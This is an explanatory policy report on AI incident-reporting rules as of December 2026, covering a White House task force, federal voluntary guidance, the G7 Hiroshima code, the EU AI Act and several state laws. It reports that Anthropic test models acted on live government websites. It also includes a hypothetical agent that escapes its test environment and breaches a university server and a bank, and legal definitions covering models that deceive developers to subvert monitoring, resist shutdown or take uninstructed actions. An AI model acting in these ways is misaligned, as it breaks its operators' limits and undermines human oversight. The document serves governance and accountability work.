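On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal policy on AI. The name comes from an executive order he had signed five days earlier, in which he told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office.

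Within days, Anthropic reported that models it was testing had acted on live government websites. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) described the administration's reaction on 9 October. The Force said that reporting and remedying such incidents was a national security duty and not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays a news agency's summary of the story. According to that summary, the story doesn't specify how the government would check compliance or what would happen to companies that don't comply.

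The Force's leaders repeated the message the following week. They said they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

The demand does not seem to be legally binding. A federal agency generally needs a power from Congress to compel private companies to report, and it normally uses that power by issuing a formal rule. The Force doesn't appear to have named such a power, and it has not issued a rule. It did not discuss any new laws or rules when it first met on 15 October, according to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites. Two days later, Clayton described incidents like Anthropic's as the reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), which suggests that reporting was not yet mandatory.

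Companies still have reasons to do what the Force asks. Ferguson's commission can take action against unfair or deceptive practices, which might include hiding a known danger from customers. Michael's department is a major buyer of AI. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* summarises an interview in which Kupor said that developers must notify the government when problems arise, and that existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility are ways to hold them accountable. But those laws mostly deal with harm after it has happened, and they don't set a deadline for reporting near misses.

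As late as the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout. That seems a fair description of the federal position, but it leaves out California.

#### The process that Emil Michael is designing

Developers also need to know where to send a report and what to put in it. At the 15 October meeting, the Force assigned Michael to design a process for this. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the process as a way for AI laboratories to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. According to Stan, it should give the government early warning and also cover jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safety rules.

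The process was still unfinished when the Force met on 12 November. Michael spoke there about progress on national standards under which AI developers would report security incidents and share information on cyber threats, according to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*. No form, deadline or reporting address appears to have followed by early December. The Force has 120 days from its October meeting to make recommendations, so they are due in about mid-February 2027. Until the process exists, a developer that wants to comply must decide for itself which officials to tell.

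Officials at the November meeting also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and other operators of critical infrastructure to disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already supports this kind of exchange and gives legal protection to some of the monitoring that companies do to defend their networks. It was due to expire in December 2026. If Congress lets it lapse, companies will lose some legal protection while the government is asking them to share more information.

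#### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, does not commit them to report AI incidents to the government. It is a one-page voluntary agreement, although Trump has called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring list its four commitments: controls that monitor models in training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

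Under the Accord, a company reports incidents to its own board and need not report them to anyone else. This could still improve reporting under other rules, because an auditor may find incidents that engineers overlooked, and directors who know about an incident may be reluctant to hide it. According to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies said on 3 December that they would form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026. They aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027.

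Kupor has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while government officials could still verify compliance and take enforcement action. This would go beyond the current Accord.

### Ten voluntary practices from three agencies

The most detailed federal document came out on 16 October 2026, the day after the Force's first meeting. Three agencies wrote it: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects government secrets; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The document sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

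The practices cover control incidents, in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits. They also cover near misses. Hoefer points out that the Force's demand is broader because it includes cases where people attack or misuse a model.

The first seven practices cover preventing, detecting, stopping and recovering from these incidents, and several determine how good a later report can be. Frances Green of the law firm Epstein Becker Green writes in the National Law Review that developers should preserve the model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour), its logs and even the actions that a safeguard blocked. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them.

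#### The reporting stage

The last three practices cover reporting. They have different audiences:

- Practice 8 is about the people affected. The developer should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if they were not its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with those who are responding to the incident.
- Practice 9 is about the government. The developer should first meet any legal duty to report, including duties to CISA and law enforcement. It should then voluntarily tell specialist centres at NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses.
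- Practice 10 is about the public. The developer should share details where appropriate and as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA.

Suppose a developer is testing an agent in a closed environment. The agent finds a way out, uses a weakness in a university's server to reach a bank, and copies some files. Under practice 8, the developer would tell both the university and the bank, even though the agent only passed through the university's server. Under practice 9, it would make any legally required report, then explain to the two centres what the agent did without instruction and why. The voluntary report should focus on the agent rather than on how someone got into the bank, which is the focus of an ordinary cybersecurity report, because the bank's weakness was not the reason the agent left its test environment.

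If the developer had stopped the agent at the edge of the test environment, practice 9 of the federal guidance would still invite a report of the near miss. California's SB 53 wouldn't require one unless the agent's behaviour met the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The federal guidance has less legal force than SB 53 but covers far more events.

NIST's slides for a May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing, which is a continuing exchange meant for learning, from incident reporting, which is a formal notification to a designated authority. The voluntary part of practice 9 falls somewhere between the two because it names the government bodies that should be notified of an event but doesn't require anyone to notify them.

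#### Will companies follow the practices?

The document is expressly not legal or compliance guidance, but Green expects it to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably. Insurers may put the definition of a control incident into their questionnaires, and customers may write it into contracts. A company that ignores the practices and later faces a lawsuit could then have to explain why.

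The risk of lawsuits also gives companies a reason not to report. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know. Green advises companies to consider having a lawyer direct their investigations so that the findings stay legally protected. This is sensible for each company, but it could leave the government with less detailed reports. In describing the ten practices, Green mentions no protection like the one American pilots get when they report mistakes to NASA.

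The NIST centre that would receive the reports, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is also small. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that it had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent head. It had also stopped publishing its research. That would make it hard for the centre to pass on the lessons from one developer's report to the rest of the industry. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics fear that this could politicise the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money.

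According to MeriTalk, NIST also intends to update its main guide to handling computer security incidents so that it covers AI, and may add a section on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. It will examine what AI incident reports and shared evidence need to contain. Its road map has no deadlines.

### Older laws that can apply to an AI incident

Some general laws already require reports of events in which AI played a part. None of them was written for AI agents, so they apply only when the event also falls into a more familiar category.

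The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies with shares on the stock market to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The disclosure describes the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. That decision may come well after the company discovers the incident, but the company must make it without unreasonable delay.

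The SEC's rule covers attacks on a company's own systems and information. If a developer's agent breaks into another company, the victim may have to disclose the incident if it is listed and the damage is material. The developer would have to report under this rule only if the incident also put its own systems or data at risk. Other securities rules might require it to tell investors if, for example, the incident exposed it to large lawsuits. Many leading developers have been private companies, which the rule does not cover, but this is changing. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026.

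Laws on personal data can also apply. According to Channel NewsAsia, all 50 states require companies to notify people when a security breach exposes certain personal information, and some require them to notify a regulator. Federal laws add duties for certain healthcare and financial companies. These rules help a person whose records an AI agent has copied, but not someone who loses a job or a hospital appointment because of a faulty model.

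#### CIRCIA

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) could matter more. It requires CISA to make operators of critical infrastructure report significant cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. But companies have no duty to report under the act until CISA issues a final rule. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and moved its target to May 2026. In November 2026, the Force was still discussing ways to encourage these operators to report, which suggests that a general duty was not yet in effect.

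CISA's 2024 proposal would cover most larger companies in 16 sectors, including energy, healthcare and information technology, so it could well cover a large AI developer. The duty to report would again fall mainly on the victim, such as a power company whose control system an AI agent had shut down. CIRCIA would probably not require a report if a developer's agent breached its limits without compromising anyone's network, for example by sending money it had permission to handle to the wrong account.

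### Bills before Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would create the general federal reporting duty that the United States now lacks. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Department of Commerce would decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers of those models would have to report dangerous activity to the department within seven days of discovering it.

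Reportable events include stolen model weights, attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI on its own. Some of these are hazards in the OECD's sense. A developer could send a first report with what it knows and add to it later. In the most serious cases, Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours. It could also share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies where appropriate.

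The seven-day limit would be shorter than California's 15 days but longer than New York's 72 hours. SB 53 uses a fixed amount of computing power to determine who is covered, and a company can calculate this for itself. Moran's bill would instead let the Commerce Department designate models by what they can do, so it could include a dangerous model trained with little computing power. Nobody would have to report under the bill until the department had made its designations.

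Another bill would give some AI suppliers 72 hours to notify the Pentagon of anything that posed an acute national security risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). It would apply to companies that have at least $100 million in defence contracts for AI and that either spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. The bill mainly targets spying, theft and sabotage, so it would not cover many ordinary AI failures.

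A third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, may also change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November to expand incident reporting. The bill's Republican co-author had not agreed to her changes.

All three bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. The Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and some of their allies want mandatory AI incident reporting. Moran now co-chairs a cross-party group of House members on AI safety, so a new version of his bill could find support in both parties. President Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override his veto.

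### Reporters, recipients and deadlines

The table lists the main duties, requests and proposals as they stand in December 2026.

| Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers, after a critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Binding; fines of up to $1 million, for large developers only |
| Frontier developers, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours from discovery | Binding under California law; same fines |
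| Large developers under New York's RAISE Act | New York State | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Binding from 1 January 2027; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Listed companies, after a material cybersecurity incident | The public, through the SEC | 4 business days from judging it material | Binding |
| Companies whose data breach exposes certain personal information | The people affected, and sometimes regulators | Differs by state and industry | Binding |
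| Operators of critical infrastructure under CIRCIA | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | Law passed in 2022, but the duty depends on a final rule |
| AI developers, after incidents involving their models | Federal officials; process still in design | Immediately | White House demand with no stated penalty or enforcement |
| Organisations that train or test AI agents | Affected parties, centres at NIST and the NSA, and the public | No fixed number of days | Voluntary guidance |
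| The six companies that signed the White House Accord | Their own board committees | None for individual incidents | Voluntary commitment |
| Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates | Department of Commerce | 7 days from discovery | Bill: AI Incident Reporting Act |
| The Pentagon's largest AI suppliers | Department of Defense | 72 hours | Bill: S. 5601 |

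## What does the G7's Hiroshima code ask about incidents, and how does it relate to national law?

The G7's Hiroshima code is a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. It asks them to look for incidents after they release a system and to share what they learn with other developers, governments and the public. The code doesn't define an incident, set a deadline for reports or name an authority to receive them, and nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. A company that follows the code must still file every report that EU or American law requires.

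The G7 is a group of seven large democracies whose meetings the EU also attends. Its leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Japan in May 2023, as generative AI was spreading quickly. The G7 published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023. In the introduction, the G7 asks organisations to follow the code "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The G7 therefore expected laws to follow. The EU has since passed its AI Act, and California passed SB 53 almost two years after the code was published.

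### What the code asks developers to do

The code lists eleven actions, two of which deal directly with incidents. Action 2 covers the period after a system's release, when developers should "identify and mitigate vulnerabilities, and, where appropriate, incidents and patterns of misuse". This means monitoring the system in use, fixing problems and keeping records of reported incidents. The code also encourages developers to help users and outside researchers report problems, for example by paying a bounty to anyone who finds a weakness and discloses it responsibly.

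Action 2 mostly covers a company's internal work. Action 4 asks developers to "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" with industry, governments, civil society and academia. The information to share includes evaluation results, safety and security risks, and dangerous capabilities, whether or not the developer intended them. Developers should report relevant information to the public and share it with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate", while protecting intellectual property.

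Action 4 also covers "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". The OECD uses "AI actor" to mean a person or organisation that plays an active part in developing or using an AI system, so the phrase does not refer to AI agents. An agent that escaped from its test environment would still fall under Action 4, because the escape would reveal a safety risk and probably an unintended capability.

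Action 4 is broader than the laws in that it covers information shared before any harm occurs. It also applies throughout a system's life, including testing, whereas Action 2 applies only once the system is in use.

### What the code leaves open

A company that wants to follow the code has to settle for itself most of the questions that a reporting law answers:

- **Threshold:** the code doesn't define "incident" or state how serious one must be.
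- **Recipient:** it names no authority in any country.
- **Deadline:** it gives no number of days and doesn't ask for prompt reporting.
- **Content:** it has no form or list of facts for describing an incident.
- **Follow-up:** it doesn't ask the authority that receives the information to investigate or pass it on.
- **Sanction:** it sets no penalty for staying silent.

In the hospital example, where a model update led an ordering agent to switch off a safety alert, Action 4 is clearly meant to have the developer warn Belgium, New York and Japan, along with other developers whose agents might do the same. But the developer could describe the failure at an industry meeting six months later, tell no government, and still argue that it had shared the information "as appropriate".

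It is also unclear whether the code applies to the Dutch firm that built the agent. The code addresses developers of "the most advanced AI systems" but gives no threshold, such as an amount of computing power. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, think the G7 probably avoided a rigid definition so the code could adapt as the technology changed. The vagueness probably also made agreement easier among governments with different views on regulation. The code expressly allows each jurisdiction to implement the actions in its own way.

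### How the Hiroshima reporting framework works

In the code, the G7 promised to develop ways to monitor whether organisations follow it. Ministers repeated the promise in Trento, Italy, in March 2024, and the OECD tested a questionnaire that summer. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* dates the official launch to 7 February 2025. Organisations submitted 25 reports in the first round, which ran until the end of that year.

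The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework in late May 2026 to attract smaller companies and organisations that use AI without training their own models. More than 50 companies had already promised to complete it, according to IT-Online's *OECD launches streamlined Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026). By 19 November the OECD had listed 35 reports for 2026, from developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a South Korean school. At least 15 of the 25 organisations from the first round had reported again.

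#### The questions on incidents

Version 1 had 39 questions, and eight of them mentioned incidents. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* asked about four things:

- **Finding incidents:** what practices the organisation uses to identify them, and whether it uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to spot risks.
- **Hearing from outsiders:** whether third parties can report incidents, whether a wide range of people can use the reporting channel, and whether the organisation rewards responsible disclosure.
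- **Responding:** how the organisation deals with incidents, including after a system's release, and whether it keeps internal records of the steps it takes.
- **Telling others:** how it shares information about incidents, and whether it reports them publicly.

All eight questions are about an organisation's general practices. They do not cover how many incidents it had last year, what happened in any of them or whether it told a regulator. A developer with no incidents and one with forty could therefore both truthfully give the same answers.

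The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* keeps the same seven themes, one of which covers organisational governance and incident management, but the form is more structured. Respondents first tick their role, such as model developer, and several later questions combine tick-boxes with space for an explanation. Version 2.0 also adds questions about AI agents. The OECD still describes the framework as a way to report on "practices and policies", and incident reporting is one of the areas it covers.

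#### Why the framework can't receive incident reports

A company can describe a real incident in its answers, but the framework would be a poor place to report one. The OECD publishes every response in full under the respondent's name, without first reviewing, verifying or redacting it. It tells organisations to leave out anything confidential or sensitive, but a useful early incident report often contains that kind of information, such as an unfixed security flaw or a victim's name.

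The framework is also slow. Updates are yearly, and publication can take months after a report is submitted. The OECD's website gives 2 October 2026 as the publication date of all 31 reports submitted between June and September. That is fast enough for a description of company policy, but too slow to warn a hospital to switch off a faulty agent.

### What the submissions reveal

The OECD published its analysis of the first 20 submissions in September 2025. Larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and shared information in their contracts with clients, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). Contracts may be a practical way to warn customers, but they do not inform authorities, competitors or affected members of the public.

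For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined 24 submissions, interviewed people involved with the framework and received 110 survey responses. They don't count how many organisations share incidents with authorities or publish them, but they explain why it would be hard to draw firm conclusions from such a count.

One problem is that the organisations described different things. Thirteen wrote about company-wide practices, one wrote mainly about specific models and ten mixed the two. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers. If one company describes how it handles complaints about a chatbot and another how its whole security department works, a reader can't easily tell which is better prepared for an incident.

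The amount of detail varied just as much. Anthropic answered the 39 questions in 10 pages, OpenAI in 30 and Microsoft in 60, according to Bogen and colleagues. Length is a poor guide to substance, though. TELUS Digital, a Canadian digital services company, submitted 43 pages even though it marked several sections as not applicable because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems. A third of all submissions relied heavily on links to other documents, which a company can later change or delete.

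The more serious problem is that readers can't check the answers. Most organisations didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do, and they gave few figures to support their claims. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the wording of the questions. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which encouraged a general yes. The incident questions have the same weakness, because a company can truthfully answer that it documents its response to incidents even if its records are minimal and nobody reads them.

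Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations state which parts of their submissions an independent auditor has checked. They also suggest that a company could update its report after a major incident instead of waiting for the annual cycle. This would connect the framework to real events for the first time. If a company described its monitoring as thorough but an agent then went unnoticed for a week, readers could see what the company changed afterwards. The update would still be voluntary, and a company would have little reason to draw attention to its own failure.

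Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations and met objections to their idea of scoring or ranking the reports, according to Bogen and colleagues. A ranking would help customers choose a careful supplier, but because the framework is voluntary, it might also drive away companies that expected to do badly. Neither Meta nor xAI was among the 25 organisations that reported in the first round.

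#### What version 2.0 makes easier to compare

The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a blog post of 23 November 2026, is the first in a series on the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. It explains that the tick-boxes show how many organisations claim to follow a practice, while the written answers show how they do it. This partly solves the comparability problem, because readers no longer have to infer from a long essay whether a company has a particular safeguard.

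The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, gives the first detailed results, which are about AI agents. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks agents create, and 16 describe how they cover agents when managing risk over a system's life. Only eight describe assessments that go beyond the model to include things like its tools, data and memory, and the systems it connects to.

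The last figure matters most for control incidents. A model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous when it has access to a payment system. A company that assesses only the model may not realise what its agent can access until something has gone wrong. But these figures come from the organisations' own descriptions, so the 18 that didn't describe a wider assessment may still carry one out, and the eight that did may do it badly.

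The OECD plans a fuller analysis of reports submitted by 15 January 2027. Even with better questions, that analysis can show only how organisations say they prepare for incidents. Checking whether the preparations work would require comparing the answers with reports of actual incidents, most of which are confidential.

### How well does the code fit with national law?

Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the code with AI regulation in the G7 countries and found "a high degree of interoperability". They argue that G7 members already share principles such as transparency, risk management and respect for human rights. Most companies that develop advanced AI are based in G7 countries, so compatible rules there would spare those companies duplicate compliance costs.

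The article appeared in February 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply and before SB 53 became law. Its claim is also about the code as a whole. That claim is harder to support for the incident rules, because a report needs a trigger, a recipient and a deadline as well as shared principles.

| | Hiroshima code (voluntary) | EU AI Act, Article 55 (binding) | California's SB 53 (binding) |
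|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of advanced AI, with no fixed threshold | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Frontier developers |
| What they report | Incidents, risks and dangerous capabilities, without definitions | Serious incidents | Critical safety incidents |
| Who receives it | Other developers, governments, civil society, academia and the public | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services |
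| When | No deadline | Without undue delay; the voluntary EU code of practice adds limits in days | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
| Penalty for not reporting | None | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million, for large developers only |

The two laws supply most of what the code lacks: a defined event, a named office, a time limit and a penalty. But the code covers two things that the laws mostly leave out.

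Action 4 of the Hiroshima code also covers events below the legal thresholds for reporting. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 points out that the AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents" but not of "incidents", a word the Act doesn't define. If a pharmacist catches an AI agent's mistake before any patient is harmed, the developer may owe no report under either law, but Action 4 would still encourage it to share the safety information it has.

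Action 4 also asks developers to share information with one another, which could prevent the same failure from happening at a second company. Article 55 and SB 53 require developers to report to a public authority, but neither requires them to warn competitors. This sharing is the code's most useful contribution on incidents, though it depends on companies giving competitors potentially embarrassing information.

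Habuka and Socol de la Osa are right that the code and the laws are broadly aligned. A company can follow the code and the laws without contradiction, because the code's requests are flexible enough to be compatible with almost any legal duty. But the code provides almost nothing that would let authorities use each other's reports. It has no shared definition of an incident, no common data fields, no legal recognition of reports made elsewhere and no channel between authorities.

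The article offers some support for this narrower reading. Habuka and Socol de la Osa propose adding a common AI governance vocabulary and more closely aligned standards to the code, which would matter much less if the rules already worked together in detail. They also acknowledge that voluntary guidelines can't guarantee compliance.

#### Overlap between the questionnaire and EU rules

In June 2026, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, compared the questionnaire in version 2.0 of the Hiroshima reporting framework with the EU's AI Act and code of practice. Ségerie and Salter report in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover. Of those, 58% align strongly or partly with the EU requirements, which is a little under half of the whole questionnaire.

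These percentages cover every subject in the questionnaire, from cybersecurity to the labelling of AI-generated content, so they don't show how closely the incident questions match. They do suggest that a company that has written an incident procedure for the EU's code of practice can reuse it to answer the Hiroshima questions. Less can be reused in the other direction, because a general description of an incident procedure lacks the dates, causes and corrective measures that the AI Office needs after a particular accident.

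### Does following the code satisfy any legal duty?

No law in the EU or California treats following the Hiroshima code as a substitute for reporting an incident. The OECD likewise says that taking part in its framework "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks".

The EU's code of practice is more closely tied to the law than the Hiroshima code. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives regard it as an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act, as act legal explains. A company that relied on its Hiroshima practices instead would have to persuade the Commission that they had led it to report "without undue delay". That would be difficult unless the company had set strict deadlines of its own, because the Hiroshima code has none.

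California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain in their published frameworks how they take international standards and industry best practices into account. A developer could mention the Hiroshima code there, but this would not replace incident reports.

A developer that complies with the law also follows part of the code. When it reports a serious incident to the AI Office, it shares information with a relevant public authority, as Action 4 recommends. Telling other developers or the public and submitting information to the OECD are separate steps that the law does not require.

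Voluntary statements can still have legal consequences. Organisations that completed version 1 of the questionnaire had to confirm that their answers were accurate and truthful. If a company falsely tells the public that it has a working system for handling incidents, the US Federal Trade Commission might treat the claim as deceptive. The legal problem would be the false statement, not the failure to follow the code.

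Governments could also give the framework more weight without making it compulsory. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could count a meaningful report in a company's favour when they buy AI or fund projects. This would give companies a commercial reason to take part, but also a reason to make their practices sound better than they are. The OECD's current policy of publishing answers without checking them would then be much harder to defend.

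### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made another set of voluntary promises at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under these Frontier AI Safety Commitments, they agreed to publish safety frameworks, decide which severe risks would be intolerable and explain what they would do if a model reached that level of risk.

The commitments contain less about incidents than the Hiroshima code does. The companies agreed to work towards sharing information and to encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities. If details of how they carry out the commitments are too sensitive to publish, the companies should still share those details with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, as appropriate. But the companies did not promise to report incidents to anyone. The commitments focus on what a company learns about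 a model's risks through assessment, so a company could keep every commitment and never tell a government about an accident that its assessments did not predict.

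## Do the rules mean the same thing by a reportable incident?

The rules differ on what counts as a reportable incident. Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is reportable because of the harm it led to. California, New York and Illinois share a narrower definition, which mostly depends on how the harm came about. The voluntary federal guidance covers AI agents that break their operator's limits, even if no harm follows. The Hiroshima code doesn't define an incident.

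### The EU's "serious incident"

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an AI system's malfunction, or an incident with the system, counts as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- someone's death, or serious damage to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption to the way critical infrastructure is managed or run
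- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The severity required varies a good deal. The line on fundamental rights doesn't contain the word "serious", so on the wording alone a single unlawful rejection of a job applicant could be enough. The line on infrastructure is the strictest, because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. If a faulty AI system cuts off a city's power for six hours, the disruption is certainly serious, but it is hard to call it irreversible once the power is restored.

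The Act sets no numerical threshold for harm to property. Under the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, the assessment would take into account how significant the property is and whether the damage is permanent, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). For environmental harm, the draft refers to existing directives that presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems.

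The causal test is fairly loose. If a hospital's triage tool wrongly rates a patient as low priority and a doctor sends the patient home, where the patient dies, the tool may have indirectly led to the death even though the doctor made the decision. The provider must report the incident if a causal link is reasonably likely, even without proof.

Providers of high-risk systems must also report a "widespread infringement". The term covers a breach of EU law that has harmed, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests in at least two member states other than the one where it began or where the company responsible is based. It also covers the same operator committing the same breach in at least three member states at once. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring reports before harm occurs, but it leaves out most near misses because they don't involve breaches of law on that scale.

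#### Applying the definition to models

The definition refers to an AI system, meaning a whole product such as a chatbot, while Article 55 applies to companies that provide the underlying model. The EU's voluntary code of practice deals with this by looking at the model's part in the event. For example, signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure if their model "causes or is reasonably suspected to have caused" it, as ALLAI explain. The code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so signatories have promised to report more than the Act's definition clearly covers.

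It is less certain whether Article 55 applies to a model still in development. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report damage caused by an unreleased model during a test. That argument would be weaker if the developer already sold an earlier version of the same model.

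### One definition in three American states

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the California Legislature attached a different condition to each. A frontier developer must report:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, if death or bodily injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
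- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere doesn't count.

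These conditions set uneven thresholds. If a developer loses control of an agent and someone breaks a finger as a result, the incident is reportable, because any bodily injury is enough. If the agent instead destroys $900 million of property without injuring anyone, then on the most natural reading the developer doesn't have to report it unless the agent also deceived the developer. The definition has no equivalent of the EU's provisions on fundamental rights and the environment.

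Deception is the only one of the four that requires no harm. The model must deceive its developer, so deceiving a customer doesn't count. Deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" is also excluded, but the same deception during ordinary training or internal coding work could be reportable if it demonstrated enough additional risk. SB 53 provides no way to measure that increase, and it doesn't define "loss of control" either.

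#### The New York and Illinois versions

The newer New York and Illinois laws repeat California's four kinds of incident almost word for word, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the amended text; an earlier version tied incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage, according to Sidhu and colleagues. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk as "virtually identical" to California's and New York's.

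The laws differ more in how sure a developer must be before the deadline starts running. California gives the developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident but doesn't explain when a suspicion becomes a discovery. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours from a reasonable belief, and requires the report to go to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general. A developer therefore can't postpone the deadline in New York or Illinois by delaying its formal conclusion.

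New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California and Illinois encourage developers to report similar incidents involving less powerful models, but don't require it.

### The federal "control incident"

The voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published in October 2026 defines an "SI control incident" by what an agent does. According to the National Law Review, an incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The policies can be implicit, so an action can count even if the operator didn't foresee it and ban it in writing.

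No person or property has to suffer. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments, unauthorised contact with outsiders and unauthorised movements of physical machinery.

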